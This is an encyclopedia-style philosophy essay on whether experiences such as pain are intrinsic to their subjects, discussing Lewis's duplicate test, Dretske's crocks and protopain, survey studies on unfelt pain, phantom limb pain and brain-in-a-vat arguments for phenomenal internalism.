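# Whether experiences are intrinsic to those who have them or depend on something outside them

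## What "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" mean for an experience

Philosophers of mind disagree about whether an experience, such as a pain, depends only on what its subject is like in itself or also on the subject's relations to other things. Suppose a woman in a dentist's waiting room has a toothache, and somewhere else there is a perfect duplicate of her, with the same parts arranged in the same way. Only their surroundings and pasts differ. The woman has lived for forty years, while the duplicate came into being a minute ago on a distant planet, or is a small part of some much larger system. If any such duplicate must also have a toothache that feels the same, then the toothache is intrinsic to the woman. If the duplicate could feel something different, or nothing, then the toothache is extrinsic, meaning that it depends at least partly on things outside her. The answer matters for ethics because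 a pain that depended on surroundings could begin or end without any change in the person who suffers it.

The experiences at issue are cases of phenomenal consciousness. Hedda Hassel Mørch's *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?* (2019) defines a system as phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for it to exist, or if it has some kind of subjective experience. There is something it is like for a person to have a toothache, but presumably nothing it is like to be the tooth. An experience also has a phenomenal character, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* describes as the specific way it seems to someone to have that experience. So the duplicate might differ from the woman in whether she feels anything, or only in how it feels.

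These definitions do not settle what phenomenal consciousness is made of. In *Concepts of Consciousness*, Ned Block takes phenomenal properties to be distinct from any cognitive, representational or functional property, which he says is the controversial part of his position. But someone who thinks feeling a toothache is just having a brain state with a certain function can use the same definitions.

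### Duplicates

The usual account of "intrinsic" comes from the philosopher David Lewis, in *Extrinsic properties* (1999). A thing has its intrinsic properties because of how that thing itself is, and nothing else. Lewis's examples are shape, charge and internal structure. A thing may have its extrinsic properties because of how some larger whole is, and his examples are being a brother, being in debt and being within three miles of Carfax. This gives a test for telling them apart, since perfect duplicates always share their intrinsic properties but can differ in their extrinsic ones when their surroundings differ.

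Mørch illustrates the contrast with height. A person's height doesn't change when someone else enters the room, but the tallest person in the room stops being the tallest if someone taller enters, even though their own height stays the same. Similarly, Xanthippe became a widow when Socrates died, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) notes, his death was not in itself a change in her.

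Lewis noticed that his first definitions were circular, since perfect duplicates are just things with the same intrinsic properties. Theodore Sider (2003), in *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, describes Lewis's later solution. This solution takes as basic the idea of a "perfectly natural" property or relation, roughly one of the most fundamental ones, on whose distribution everything else depends. Two things are duplicates if their parts match in all their perfectly natural properties and relations. An intrinsic property is then one that can never differ between duplicates.

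The word "can" matters here because the comparison has to include merely possible duplicates. Suppose no man has a mass of 500 kg. Then no two actual duplicates differ in whether they are a popular man of 500 kg, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this property is extrinsic, because popularity is. So the argument can use the woman's twin on the distant planet even if the twin doesn't exist.

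A physical duplicate is not always a perfect duplicate, either. Some philosophers think there could be a zombie, a creature physically indiscernible from a conscious person but without any experience. Even if they are right, a zombie twin of the woman would not show that her toothache is extrinsic. If experience is a fundamental feature of the world, the zombie lacks one of her fundamental properties and so is not her perfect duplicate. Physicalism, the view that consciousness is a physical property, also leaves open whether experience is intrinsic, since being the tallest person in the room is presumably as physical a property as height, yet it is extrinsic.

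An intrinsic property need not be essential. A headache that lasts an hour may be intrinsic to the sufferer during that hour, even though the sufferer exists without it before and after. An intrinsic property can also involve relations. Having longer legs than arms, as most people do, is a matter of how parts of a person relate to each other, but it is intrinsic because any duplicate of that person would have it too. Likewise, a pain could be a pattern of interaction among millions of neurons and still be intrinsic to the brain they make up. G. E. Moore's distinction between what is good in itself and what is good as a means is a separate one, because it concerns value. A pain might be bad in itself, rather than because of what it leads to, even if being a pain were an extrinsic property.

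To show that the woman's toothache is intrinsic, we have to show that she would still have it however her surroundings changed. Imagining her with the toothache in an otherwise empty universe is not enough, because the toothache might still depend on the absence of other things. Lewis's counterexample was the property of being alone in the universe, which a solitary object can have but would lose if anything else existed, so it is not intrinsic.

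A property is extrinsic if even one pair of duplicates can differ in whether they have it, but some instances of an extrinsic property may not depend on their surroundings. For example, being either made of tin or married is extrinsic, because one of two duplicate people may be married and the other not. Yet a piece of tin has this property whatever its surroundings. Pain could conceivably be similar, in which case an argument that some pains depend on the world outside the sufferer would not show that all pains do.

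### Causes and constituents

Nobody doubts that surroundings affect experience. Mørch gives the example of removing the oxygen from a room. The people inside would quickly lose consciousness, but the direct cause would be the resulting damage to their brains. If the oxygen could somehow be removed while their brains kept working exactly as before, then on her account they would stay conscious. Consciousness therefore depends on oxygen causally. It would depend on oxygen constitutively only if the presence of oxygen were part of what makes it the case that someone is conscious. Xanthippe's widowhood does depend constitutively on her husband's death, because his death makes her a widow even if she hasn't heard about it and nothing in her has changed.

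Under Lewis's test, the causes of a property don't affect whether it is intrinsic. The person in the airless room soon has a damaged brain and is therefore not a duplicate of the person who can breathe. Shape is a more ordinary example. A stretched rubber band's shape depends on the forces pulling it, yet most philosophers who use the distinction count shape as intrinsic, because another band in exactly the same condition would have the same shape, whatever caused it.

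The oxygen case illustrates the distinction but does not prove that consciousness is intrinsic. Mørch presents the claim that consciousness would survive the miracle as an intuition, though one that very few people would resist. An intuition about oxygen has little force against philosophers who hold that experience depends constitutively on surroundings, because they point to other things, such as the objects a person perceives or the history that gave the brain its functions.

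Discussions of constitutive dependence often use the term "supervenience". One set of properties supervenes on another if two things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours, because that supervenes on the molecules. But El Greco did not paint the copy, so being painted by him does not supervene on them. To say that experience is intrinsic to a person is to say that it supervenes on how the person is in herself.

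Some of a thing's properties supervene only on a base that includes more than the thing itself. The entry on supervenience in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a dollar bill. The shapes printed on the paper supervene on its ink marks, but its being a dollar supervenes only on a larger set of facts, including who printed it and where. According to the same entry, supervenience describes how properties vary together but doesn't explain why they do. A circle's area and radius supervene on each other, but they can't each make the other what it is. So even a perfect match between experiences and brain states wouldn't explain why they match.

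### The thing that has the property

So far the toothache has been a property of the woman. But people also call a state in her, or the condition of a nerve, a pain, and whether a property is intrinsic can depend on its bearer, the thing said to have it. For example, having longer legs than arms is intrinsic to a person, but being longer than the arms is extrinsic to a leg, because an exact copy of the leg on a body with very long arms would not have that property.

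The same difference appears in functionalism, one of the main theories of mind, which holds that a state is a pain because of the role it plays in the system it belongs to, not because of what it consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives an admittedly simplified version, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of the state, anxiety and, unless a stronger desire conflicts, wincing or moaning.

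Suppose that in human beings the firing of certain nerve fibres plays this role. The same firing in a laboratory dish, with no connection to anything else, would not play it and so would not be pain. Being a pain is therefore extrinsic to the firing. The injury, the desire and the wince, however, all belong to the woman. A copy of her whole body, under the same laws of nature, would have a state with the same role, and on this simple version of the theory being in pain is intrinsic to her. (The belief on the list is a harder case, because what a belief is about may itself depend on the world outside.)

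A higher-order theorist can deny that consciousness is intrinsic to a mental state and still hold that it is intrinsic to the person. Amie Thomasson, in *After Brentano*, contrasts higher-order views, on which a mental act becomes conscious because a second act is directed at it, with one-level views, on which consciousness is an intrinsic feature of the conscious state itself. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019) describes the higher-order approach in terms of the organism, which is phenomenally conscious just in case it has a suitable inner awareness of itself as being in some mental state. Both the awareness and the state it is directed at are part of the person, so a duplicate of that person would have both.

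The question about the woman and her duplicate therefore divides into four, and each calls for a different pair of duplicates.

| Question | Bearer | Duplicates to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Does a felt condition depend on awareness of it? | A bodily or sensory condition | Two identical conditions, one of which the subject notices |
| Does a mental state depend on the rest of the mind? | A mental state, or the brain state that realises it | Two identical states in minds that make different use of them |
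| Does a subject's experience depend on the world and its history? | A whole subject | Two identical people with different surroundings or different pasts |
| Does a subject's being conscious depend on what it is part of? | A brain or a whole subject | Two identical brains, one on its own and one inside a larger system |

These questions are related. If what the woman feels depends on something outside her, it also depends on something outside each of the states within her. So an experience that is extrinsic to the person is also extrinsic to the state, but the converse does not follow, as functionalism shows. And if a state hurts purely because of how it is in itself, then anyone who contains it contains something that hurts, whatever the surroundings, though it might still be unclear who feels it. Mørch distinguishes being conscious as a whole from merely having conscious parts, as a crowd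 is normally thought to, and from merely being part of something conscious, as a single neuron is normally thought to be.

Fred Dretske's "crock" raises the first question. A crock is his word for a rock that you see, so it stops being a crock when you shut your eyes, though it is otherwise no different. On the third question, many philosophers already accept an extrinsic answer for thoughts. Lewis listed thinking of Vienna as an extrinsic property. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind*, a person's duplicate lives where people regularly use the word "arthritis" for other conditions besides inflammation of the joints, and the duplicate's "arthritis" thoughts seem to differ in content from the original's. Similarly, a hallucination and an accurate visual experience could have exactly the same basis in the brain, so which of the two a person is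 having does not supervene on the brain alone.

The duplicate's joints could still hurt in the same way, because what a thought is about is a different property from what an ache feels like. Someone can hold that the environment helps to fix what a thought is about, but that an ache feels the same in every duplicate. Philosophers disagree about whether these two claims are compatible, because some think that what an experience feels like is itself a matter of what it represents.

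The fourth question is whether a subject is conscious at all, not just what her experience is like. Sider argues that being conscious is extrinsic because it is a maximal property, meaning that large parts of a thing that has it do not have it themselves. Being a house is also maximal, since most of a house is not a second house. Mørch reports the contrary intuition that a change elsewhere cannot make a system lose consciousness unless it causes some change within the system. If that intuition is wrong, a person could stop feeling a toothache because of an event on the other side of the world, even though no signal from the event reached her and her tooth, nerve and brain did not change.

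## Dretske's rocks and crocks

Crocks first appeared in a puzzle about knowledge. Fred Dretske, in *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?* (2003), assumes that we know we are conscious and asks how. The newspaper you see would be exactly the same if you shut your eyes or were a zombie, so you can't tell from anything you see that you are seeing it. Likewise, although you can feel that glass is smoother than sandpaper, you can't feel the difference between feeling the glass and not feeling it.

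One might reply that some things, such as headaches, exist only when someone is conscious of them. A zombie might groan, hold its head and take aspirin, but it wouldn't have a headache, so anyone with a headache seems to have proof that they are conscious. Dretske invented the crock to answer this. A crock is a rock that you in particular see, so there can't be any crocks in a world where you are a zombie. But crocks won't help you find out whether you are conscious, because a crock looks exactly like any other rock. To know that you had found one, you would already have to know that you saw it.

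When you shut your eyes, a crock stops existing only in the sense that a husband does when he divorces. The rock still exists, just as the man does.

Could pains be like this? *The Epistemology of Pain*, which Dretske first gave as a lecture in 2004, contrasts pains with pencils. A pencil is still a pencil when you stop looking at it, but a stabbing sensation in your lower back stops being a pain when you stop being aware of it, because it no longer hurts. If it still exists, it is something else, which Dretske calls protopain. Protopain is to pain as a rock is to a crock, in that it has all the properties you are aware of when you are in pain and lacks only the relational property of your being aware of it.

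His example is anaesthesia. Suppose the woman in the dentist's waiting room has an inflamed nerve in her tooth, and the dentist gives her a general anaesthetic. The nerve is still just as inflamed, but she is no longer aware of it and it doesn't hurt. On the crock model, the condition of her tooth was a pain in the waiting room and is now only a protopain. If she woke up with the tooth unchanged, it would become a pain again. Dretske adds that zombies might be full of protopain, since they have bodies like ours but are never aware of them.

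### How we know we are in pain

If pains are like crocks, it is hard to see how anyone knows that they are in pain. The tooth is in the same condition whether it hurts or not, so the woman could not tell from that condition that she has a pain and not just a protopain.

Dretske thinks that you can be aware of something without knowing that you are aware of it, though some philosophers would disagree. His reason is that being aware of a thing is different from being aware of a fact. You can see an armadillo without knowing that it is an armadillo, or even what an armadillo is. Similarly, he thinks chickens and maybe even fish feel pain without knowing it, because they don't have the concept of pain. A chicken squawks because it hurts, not because it believes that it hurts, and a hungry baby cries because it feels hungry. So on this account, the awareness that makes a protopain into a pain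 is quite simple and doesn't have to be a thought about one's own mental state, as it does on some higher-order theories.

Adult human beings seem to know when they are in pain. To explain this, Dretske tentatively proposes a principle, T, that if someone understands what awareness is and is aware of something, then she knows that she is aware of it. Chickens are no exception to T, because they don't understand what awareness is. To explain why T would be true, Dretske borrows Christopher Peacocke's idea that someone who can't tell by looking, in normal conditions, whether a thing is red doesn't have the perceptual concept of red. Perhaps, similarly, nobody has the concept of awareness unless they can tell when they are aware of something.

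Dretske admits that this mostly replaces one puzzle with another. We could insist that people have the concept of being married only if they are always right about whether they are married, but then we would doubt whether anyone had the concept. Daniel Stoljar, in *Knowledge of Perception*, thinks part of the trouble is that when we ask how someone knows something, we may want either their evidence for it or an explanation of the fact that they know it. A father watching his son do somersaults may have no separate evidence that he is watching him, but there could still be an explanation of how he knows.

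This puzzle about protopain arises only if pains are like crocks, and whether pain is intrinsic also depends on that.

### An argument about intrinsic properties

Dretske asks whether we should think of pains as crocks but doesn't argue that pain is extrinsic. His two papers do supply the materials for such an argument:

1. A pain can't exist unless its owner feels it.
2. Feeling a pain is a relation between a person and something distinct from the feeling.
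3. Without that relation, something with exactly the same intrinsic properties could remain.
4. Therefore, being a pain is an extrinsic property of the thing that the person feels.

The conclusion follows by the test of duplicates. If premise 3 is true, whatever the woman feels in her tooth could have a duplicate that nobody feels, and if premise 1 is true, that duplicate is not a pain. The inference doesn't need premise 2, but premise 2 is the main reason to believe premise 3. The word "distinct" is important because a relation between a thing's own parts can be intrinsic to it. If awareness of a pain were part of the pain, removing the awareness would change the pain internally, and what remained would not be a duplicate.

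Dretske says that he is concerned only with pains that really hurt, by which he means pains that we are aware of. If "pain" were just short for "bodily condition that someone is aware of", then being a pain would be extrinsic for the same reason that being a crock is, and the argument would be sound but uninteresting. We could coin a word like that for anything without learning anything about it. The argument is interesting only if a bodily condition needs awareness in order to hurt, and not merely to count as a "pain".

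### Pains that nobody feels

Many philosophers regard premise 1 as obvious. Dretske sides with Thomas Reid and Saul Kripke, for whom, he says, unfelt pains are like invisible rainbows. On this view, someone so distracted that she isn't aware of her headache has no headache during that time. Philosophers often add that this is how everybody thinks of pain. Christopher Hill, for example, asked people whether an injured soldier who denies being in pain might have a severe pain that a fault in his brain keeps out of his consciousness. They were all inclined to dismiss the idea as absurd.

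Reuter and Sytsma (2018), in *Unfelt pain*, put cases like this to more than 1,600 native English speakers in 17 studies and found the opposite. One study described badly injured patients who become absorbed in a film or a conversation and afterwards report that they weren't aware of any pain. Of 31 participants, 90.3% said that such a patient still had the pain but wasn't feeling it. In another study, a factory worker called Sally burns her hand, takes a painkiller and says it doesn't hurt when the doctor pushes on it. Of 67 participants, 67.2% said there was still a pain in her hand.

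People may assume that a pain someone feels at two different times must have lasted through the interval. Reuter and Sytsma therefore also described a soldier who is shot in the leg, tells a medic that he feels no pain, and dies soon afterwards. Of 97 participants, 67.0% said that he had a pain but didn't feel it.

Some of the results are less one-sided. When participants were asked whether all, most, some or no pains are felt, the most popular answer was "all", with 46.1%. But Reuter and Sytsma suspect that some of them meant that all pains are felt at some time or other. When a different group was asked how much of the time you feel a pain that you have, only 8.5% answered "all of the time". Together, the studies are good evidence that unfelt pains don't strike ordinary speakers as absurd, which removes one of the main reasons for accepting premise 1. They don't show that the premise is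 false, because, as Reuter and Sytsma acknowledge, the ordinary conception of pain may not be the right one.

Reuter and Sytsma tentatively suggest that most people think of pains as qualities of disturbed parts of the body, which the owner sometimes perceives and sometimes doesn't. If that view were right, pains, like pencils, wouldn't depend on anyone's awareness, and so the pain in a burnt hand might well be intrinsic to the hand.

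Someone who wants to keep the argument could make it about hurting instead of pain. In one study, 90.2% of the 51 participants said it is possible to have a pain that doesn't hurt for a period of time, so they seem to distinguish between the two. Premise 1 would become the claim that nothing hurts unless its owner feels it, which is harder to deny, and the conclusion would be that hurting is extrinsic to what the owner feels. Sally presumably wants the painkiller to stop the hurting, too.

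Another problem for premise 1 is that pains seem to wake people up. If a pain exists only while someone experiences it, how could it wake a person from dreamless sleep? *The pain problem* (2001) argues that the sleeper is woken by a pain sensation that she doesn't know she has. Dretske could agree that she doesn't know about it, since he thinks that chickens don't know about their pains either. Or he could say that a protopain, such as an inflamed nerve, wakes her and becomes a pain only as she wakes. So the example doesn't refute premise 1, although the second reply implies that, strictly speaking, pains never wake anyone up.

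David Armstrong had a more fundamental objection, in a 1963 passage that Reuter and Sytsma quote. He thought that awareness and its objects are distinct, so there could be something just like a pain except that nobody is aware of it. But then, he said, we have every reason to call it a pain. So someone who accepts premises 2 and 3 may, for that reason, reject premise 1. To resist this, a defender of the crock argument has to say that the unfelt condition differs from a pain in another important way, because it doesn't hurt. But if what we feel can have all the same intrinsic properties without hurting, we may wonder whether the pain is the feeling rather than the thing we feel.

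### Act and object

Premise 2 fits naturally with the perceptual model of pain. On this model, feeling a pain is a kind of perception, like seeing or touching, in which we perceive a condition of our own body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* credits Armstrong and George Pitcher with the model's most influential development, in the 1960s and early 1970s. We say there is a throbbing pain in a thigh, much as we say there is an apple on a table, and we nurse the part of the body where we feel the pain. The model explains this by supposing that we perceive an injury or similar disorder there, even if we don't recognise it as damaged tissue.

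Perception involves an act of perceiving and an object perceived, so there are two versions of the model. On the object version, the woman's pain is the inflammation in her tooth, as long as she perceives it. On the act version, her pain is her perceiving the inflammation. The crock argument needs the object version, because a crock is a rock, not the seeing of a rock.

Dretske's 2003 paper contains both versions. It compares pain to a crock but also describes pain as our awareness of protopain, and it considers the objection that the second description makes for a better analogy. A crock is indistinguishable from a rock, but nobody could mistake seeing a rock for a rock, so perhaps we know that we are not zombies because we are aware of our own acts of awareness. Dretske replies that he knows he has experiences of beer bottles but doesn't perceive those experiences. In his later paper he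 sets aside the version on which pain is an act of awareness, because on that version we are aware of the injury and not of the pain, and he wants to discuss pains as things we are aware of.

Most defenders of the perceptual model, including Armstrong and Pitcher, nevertheless identify pain with the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with the example of John, who has an excruciating pain in his thigh. If the pain were simply the physical condition of his thigh, John would still be in pain after taking a perfectly effective painkiller. And if he had exactly the same excruciating experience while his thigh was healthy, he would not be in pain. Both consequences seem wrong. The crock model still has the second, but it avoids the first because it counts the condition as a pain only while John is aware of it.

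Aydede (2009), in *Is Feeling Pain the Perception of Something?*, develops this second difficulty by comparing two reports. "I see a dark discoloration on the back of my hand" is false if the hand has no such mark. But "I feel a jabbing pain in the back of my hand" can be true even if nothing is physically wrong with the hand. Aydede had had sciatica for six years when he wrote this. He felt a burning pain in his right leg, although doctors had told him that the leg was fine and that the physical disorder was in his lower spine. Their findings didn't make his report of pain in the leg false. Aydede concludes that feeling pain is not a genuine form of perception.

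Aydede notes that Hill resists this conclusion by separating what guides our use of the word "pain" from what the word refers to. We apply the word when we have a certain kind of experience, but according to Hill it refers to damage in the body. This saves the object version but creates a serious problem, because it seems to imply that a person with sciatica and a healthy leg is wrong to say there is a pain in the leg.

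Reid, writing in 1785, would have rejected premise 2. He held that the pain he feels and his feeling of it are the same thing, and that we can't separate them even in imagination. Sydney Shoemaker similarly says that feeling pain and being in pain are the same. Dretske answers that crocks and your awareness of crocks are also the same thing in this sense, since there can't be one without the other.

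That answer works better against Shoemaker than against Reid. On the crock model, being in pain is being aware of a protopain, so "being in pain" and "feeling pain" describe the same state of a person. But Reid claims that the pain itself is the feeling. A crock can lie in a garden and weigh a kilogram, so it is not the seeing of a crock. If Reid is right, the words "I feel a pain" misleadingly suggest that the pain and the feeling are two different things.

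Adverbial theories of experience are one way to spell this out. On these theories, to have a pain is to sense in a certain way, much as to give a broad smile is to smile broadly. There is a person and the state she is in, but no further item called a pain. An adverbialist can still say that the woman perceives the inflammation in her tooth by sensing in this way, and so keep the perceptual model without positing a crock.

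### Oddness and the number 3

According to premise 3, something remains when awareness is taken away. In a note, Dretske reports that Stoljar and Manuel García-Carpintero each asked him why he believes this. A husband who loses his marriage is still a man, but if you take the oddness away from the number 3, nothing is left that used to be 3. Pain might depend on awareness in the way that 3 depends on being odd, and then nothing would be left of a pain without awareness.

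Dretske replies that when we are in pain, we are aware of something distinct from the pain itself, such as its location, duration and intensity. These qualities help distinguish a splitting headache from a throbbing toothache. If the awareness stops, the qualities we were aware of remain.

Michael Tye's account of pain illustrates this reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he takes a throbbing pain to represent a rapidly pulsing disorder, a twinge to represent mild and brief damage, and an ache to represent damage inside the body without sharp boundaries. A pulsing disorder could continue in someone under an anaesthetic.

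Still, the reply is not entirely convincing. Dretske himself describes location, duration and intensity as properties of the pain, and a thing's properties don't usually outlast it, just as a concert's loudness doesn't outlast the concert. If they are instead properties of the damaged tissue, they can remain, but it is less clear that they include everything the woman is aware of. A paper cut can hurt more than a much deeper wound, so the intensity of a pain doesn't seem to be just the extent of the damage. Dretske may have felt the difficulty, since he puts a question mark after the word "stabbing" when he describes a stabbing protopain. Joseph Levine, whom Reuter and Sytsma quote, thinks the quality of a toothache doesn't seem at all like something that could be in a tooth without anyone being aware of it.

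Premise 3 doesn't follow from the first two premises, either. An older theory holds that pains are sense-data, private mental objects that exist only while someone senses them. Sense-datum theorists can accept that pains must be felt and that feeling them is a relation to an object. But on their view the object stops existing when the awareness ends, so no protopain remains. Few philosophers now believe in sense-data, partly because they are hard to reconcile with a physical world, but the theory shows that the crock is only one model of an object that depends on awareness.

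Anaesthesia supports premise 3 only on some accounts of what the woman feels. A general anaesthetic acts mainly on the brain and could leave the tissue of her tooth unchanged, whereas a local anaesthetic stops nerve fibres from carrying signals. Some perceptual theorists could say that she is aware of the activity of nociceptors, the nerve endings that respond to potentially damaging stimuli, rather than of the damaged tissue. On that account, a local anaesthetic may alter what is supposed to stay the same. The premise requires only one pair of duplicates, so the general anaesthetic may be enough to make it plausible, but only if what she feels is the physical condition of her tooth. If she feels an ache whose nature is to be felt, nothing in the anaesthetised tooth is a duplicate of it.

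### Phantom pain

Many people who have lost a limb still feel pain in it. In *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain*, a telephone survey of adults with amputations in two South African provinces, 71.73% had phantom limb pain. An earlier meta-analysis by the same team put the figure at 64%.

A man with a cramping pain in a missing foot is in pain, but he has no foot to be aware of. Kripke held that anyone in the same epistemic situation as someone who has a pain also has a pain, and by that standard the missing foot makes no difference to the man's pain. This is a serious problem for the crock model, because there can't be a crock without a rock, so someone who hallucinates a rock doesn't see a crock.

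One response is that the object of his awareness is somewhere else, perhaps in the stump or the spinal cord, and that he perceives it as though it were in the foot. A disorder in his nervous system may well cause the pain, but we don't perceive everything that contributes to a perception. Activity in the optic nerve helps you see a rock, but you don't see the optic nerve. So the fact that a disorder in the man's spine causes his pain isn't enough to make it what he feels. A sense-datum theorist can say, with Frank Jackson, that the pain is a mental object located in the empty space where the foot would have been. That would give the man an object to feel, but not one that could still exist, as protopain, if he weren't aware of it.

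Dretske's account of hallucinations suggests another response. On this account, someone who hallucinates a talking white rabbit is aware of qualities such as colours, shapes and sounds, not of a rabbit or a mental image with long ears. She experiences something as having these qualities, though nothing there has them. The man with the missing foot might likewise be aware of a cramping quality that nothing has.

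This may be a good account of what phantom pain is like, but it does not support premise 3. When the awareness ends, no object with the same intrinsic properties remains, because there was no such object to begin with, and a quality that nothing has is not a duplicate of anything. Being a pain could still be extrinsic to an inflamed nerve, since one pair of duplicate nerves would be enough to show that. But then the woman's pain would be a condition of her tooth that she is aware of, and the man's would have to be a different kind of thing, even though the two might feel alike. It is simpler to say that both pains are experiences, and that only the woman's correctly represents damage in the place where she feels it. On the perceptual model, this means identifying pain with the act of awareness rather than with its object.

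### Awareness and experience

Even if all its premises were true, the crock argument would leave much unsettled. In a note to the 2003 paper, Dretske distinguishes a person's awareness of a thing from her experience of it. Awareness of a thing is a relation that includes the thing, so it is not wholly internal to the person. Macbeth can't be aware of a dagger that isn't there. According to Dretske, however, an experience is wholly internal, even though we describe it in relational terms. Macbeth's experience might have all the same non-relational aspects as that of someone who sees a real dagger, and we would then call it an experience "as of" a dagger.

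The argument is about the object of awareness. At most, it shows that the inflammation in the woman's tooth is a pain because of something outside the tooth, namely her awareness of it. Her duplicate on the distant planet has an equally inflamed nerve and a brain in exactly the same condition, and the argument gives no reason to think the duplicate's tooth hurts any less. Similarly, a rock is a crock only because you see it, but it doesn't follow that your visual experience depends on anything outside you.

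If the pain is the experience, we can still ask whether it is a pain because of how it is in itself or because of its relations to other things. Dretske says that experiences are wholly internal, but he doesn't argue for this in the note. Elsewhere he defends a theory on which the phenomenal character of an experience depends partly on things outside the subject.

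## The case that experience is intrinsic

Many philosophers agree with Dretske that an experience is wholly internal to the person who has it. Some think this is too obvious to need an argument. Others support it by imagining a brain that has never had a body.

### A brain in a vat

Suppose that a brain forms by chance in a vat of nutrients in a lifeless region of space. It has no body, no past and no ancestors. But while the woman in the waiting room has a toothache, this brain is in exactly the same condition as hers. It seems that it would have an experience just like hers, of an aching tooth, even though it has no teeth.

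Terence Horgan, John Tienson and George Graham used a case of this kind in 2004 to defend phenomenal internalism, the view that internal duplicates always have experiences of the same phenomenal character. It seems, for example, that two people could not differ in whether they have a headache unless they themselves differed in some way. Pautz, in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*, reports that all three and John Hawthorne, who calls this conviction "intuitive bedrock", stress how compelling, widespread and persistent it is.

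Brian Loar makes the case from the first-person perspective in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, where he imagines being an isolated twin of himself. The twin's perceptions and thoughts might not refer to anything, but they would still seem to be directed at things, just as Loar's do. He admits that seeming to imagine this doesn't prove that it is possible. Horgan and Tienson (2002) likewise oppose the common view that what a mental state feels like has nothing to do with what it is about. On their view, the brain in the vat could have an experience as of a tooth because of what the experience is like.

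Phantom pain is a partial real-life parallel to the brain in the vat. A man can feel a cramp in a foot he no longer has, and the brain would be like someone whose whole body was missing. But the man once had the foot, so his pain may still depend partly on his past.

If the argument works, the toothache is intrinsic to the woman's brain. It is then intrinsic to the woman too, since any duplicate of her has a duplicate of her brain. The argument doesn't cover a single mental state within the brain, because the brain in the vat also has the rest of her mind.

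Imagining a duplicate of the woman's brain in a vat may not show that her toothache is intrinsic. An exact copy of a husband might also be a husband, if he had married someone, but that wouldn't make being a husband intrinsic. The toothache is intrinsic only if every possible duplicate of her brain has it, and Pautz points out that this is a much stronger claim than that some duplicate in a vat could have it. The weaker claim is enough to refute a theory on which nobody can have a toothache without a body or a history. But when you imagine being the brain in the vat, you imagine having an experience, so you can't learn this way whether some other duplicate might have none.

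The argument therefore relies on the general conviction that duplicates can't differ in what they feel. Pautz accepts phenomenal internalism on empirical grounds, but he denies that it is obvious. When you watch a balloon deflate, the change in your experience doesn't seem to be a change inside you. Before you learned any science, you might have said that it consisted in becoming aware of a new shape out there, much as sitting next to Jane differs from sitting next to Mary. Euclid thought that we see things when rays from our eyes fall on them, and Pautz cites studies by Winer and colleagues suggesting that many people still believe something similar. On such a theory, two people with identical heads could have different experiences because their rays fell on different things. Even sense-data, as Pautz understands them, are distinct from the person who senses them, so two duplicates could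 be aware of different ones. We can't dismiss all these theories immediately, as we could if phenomenal internalism were self-evident.

Pautz allows, however, that having a headache may well seem intrinsic. So the vat argument may be more persuasive for pain than for sight. Perhaps pains are intrinsic and visual experiences are not.

Phenomenal internalism also has a problem. When you see a tomato, your experience matches the world only if something round is there. A brain in a vat with the same experience would represent roundness, although nothing physical connects it to round things rather than square ones. Pautz concludes that phenomenal internalists must treat this representing as a basic relation that we can't explain in physical terms. It also seems arbitrary that a certain pattern of neural firing should produce an experience of something round rather than square. Similarly, we can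 ask why a brain in a vat that has never had a tooth would feel the toothache as being in a tooth rather than a foot.

### Events far away

We can also test whether experience is intrinsic by changing something outside a brain while leaving the brain exactly as it is. Suppose someone in another galaxy throws a switch while the woman waits for the dentist, and no effect of this reaches her. An event that remote could make her a widow, but it is hard to believe it could stop her toothache. Mørch's example of the room without oxygen relies on the same intuition.

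Suppose the intuition were wrong and the switch did stop the toothache. Since nothing in the woman's brain would have changed, she would keep holding her jaw and telling the receptionist that her tooth hurt. The next day she would say it had hurt the whole time. A pain that could end without the sufferer ever being able to report the difference seems very unlike the pains we know.

This argument is about brains and whole subjects, and it concerns both whether someone has an experience and what the experience is like. But even if the intuition is right, pain could still be extrinsic by depending on the past, which no present event can change. A philosopher who thinks that Swampman, a duplicate of a living man that forms by chance in a swamp, would feel nothing because he has no history can agree that no present event in another galaxy could stop the woman's pain. The intuition may also be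 wrong. Mørch, developing an argument by Trenton Merricks, thinks that it conflicts with other plausible claims about consciousness.

Some philosophers offer scientific evidence instead of an intuition. Jesse Prinz, whom Pautz quotes, says that every measurable change in experience comes with a measurable change in the nervous system. Horgan and Tienson note that distant causes affect experience only through more immediate causes in the brain.

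Pautz replies that these correlations don't support either side. Thoughts about natural kinds, such as water, also change only when the brain changes, but what they are about may depend partly on the thinker's surroundings. Similarly, a brain state might produce an experience of something round only if it normally responds to round things. In ordinary people that condition always holds, so we would find the same correlation whether or not the experience depended on it. When you look from something yellow to something blue, your brain state changes, but so does the colour your brain responds to.

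A better experiment would change the surroundings and keep the brain the same. But a person whose brain was the same would give the same reports about their experiences, so scientists who relied on those reports couldn't detect a difference even if there was one.

### Seeming to be in pain

Saul Kripke contrasted pain with heat. Heat is the motion of molecules, so a fire could be hot with nobody there to feel it, and someone could have a sensation of heat when nothing near them was hot. Kripke thought neither could happen with pain, because anyone who feels as if they are in pain is in pain, and nobody is in pain without feeling it. The way a pain feels is what makes it a pain, as well as how we recognise it.

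It may seem to follow that pain is intrinsic. If a pain is nothing more than how it feels, what could anything else have to do with it? But the fact that pains must be felt doesn't show this. Every crock must be seen, and being a crock is extrinsic for exactly that reason. Pains might have to be felt because being a pain is also a relation to someone who feels it. (Reuter and Sytsma's studies also make it controversial whether pains must be felt at all.)

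Kripke claims that if it seems to you that you are in pain, then you are. The same is not true of crocks, which is why phantom pain was a problem for Dretske's model. If Kripke is right, being in pain depends only on how things seem to the sufferer, and not on the condition of a tooth or a foot.

But how things seem to the woman might itself depend on something outside her. Suppose she and her duplicate had different histories, and because of this only the woman seemed to herself to be in pain. Then only the woman would be in pain. Neither would be wrong about her own pain, but pain would still be extrinsic.

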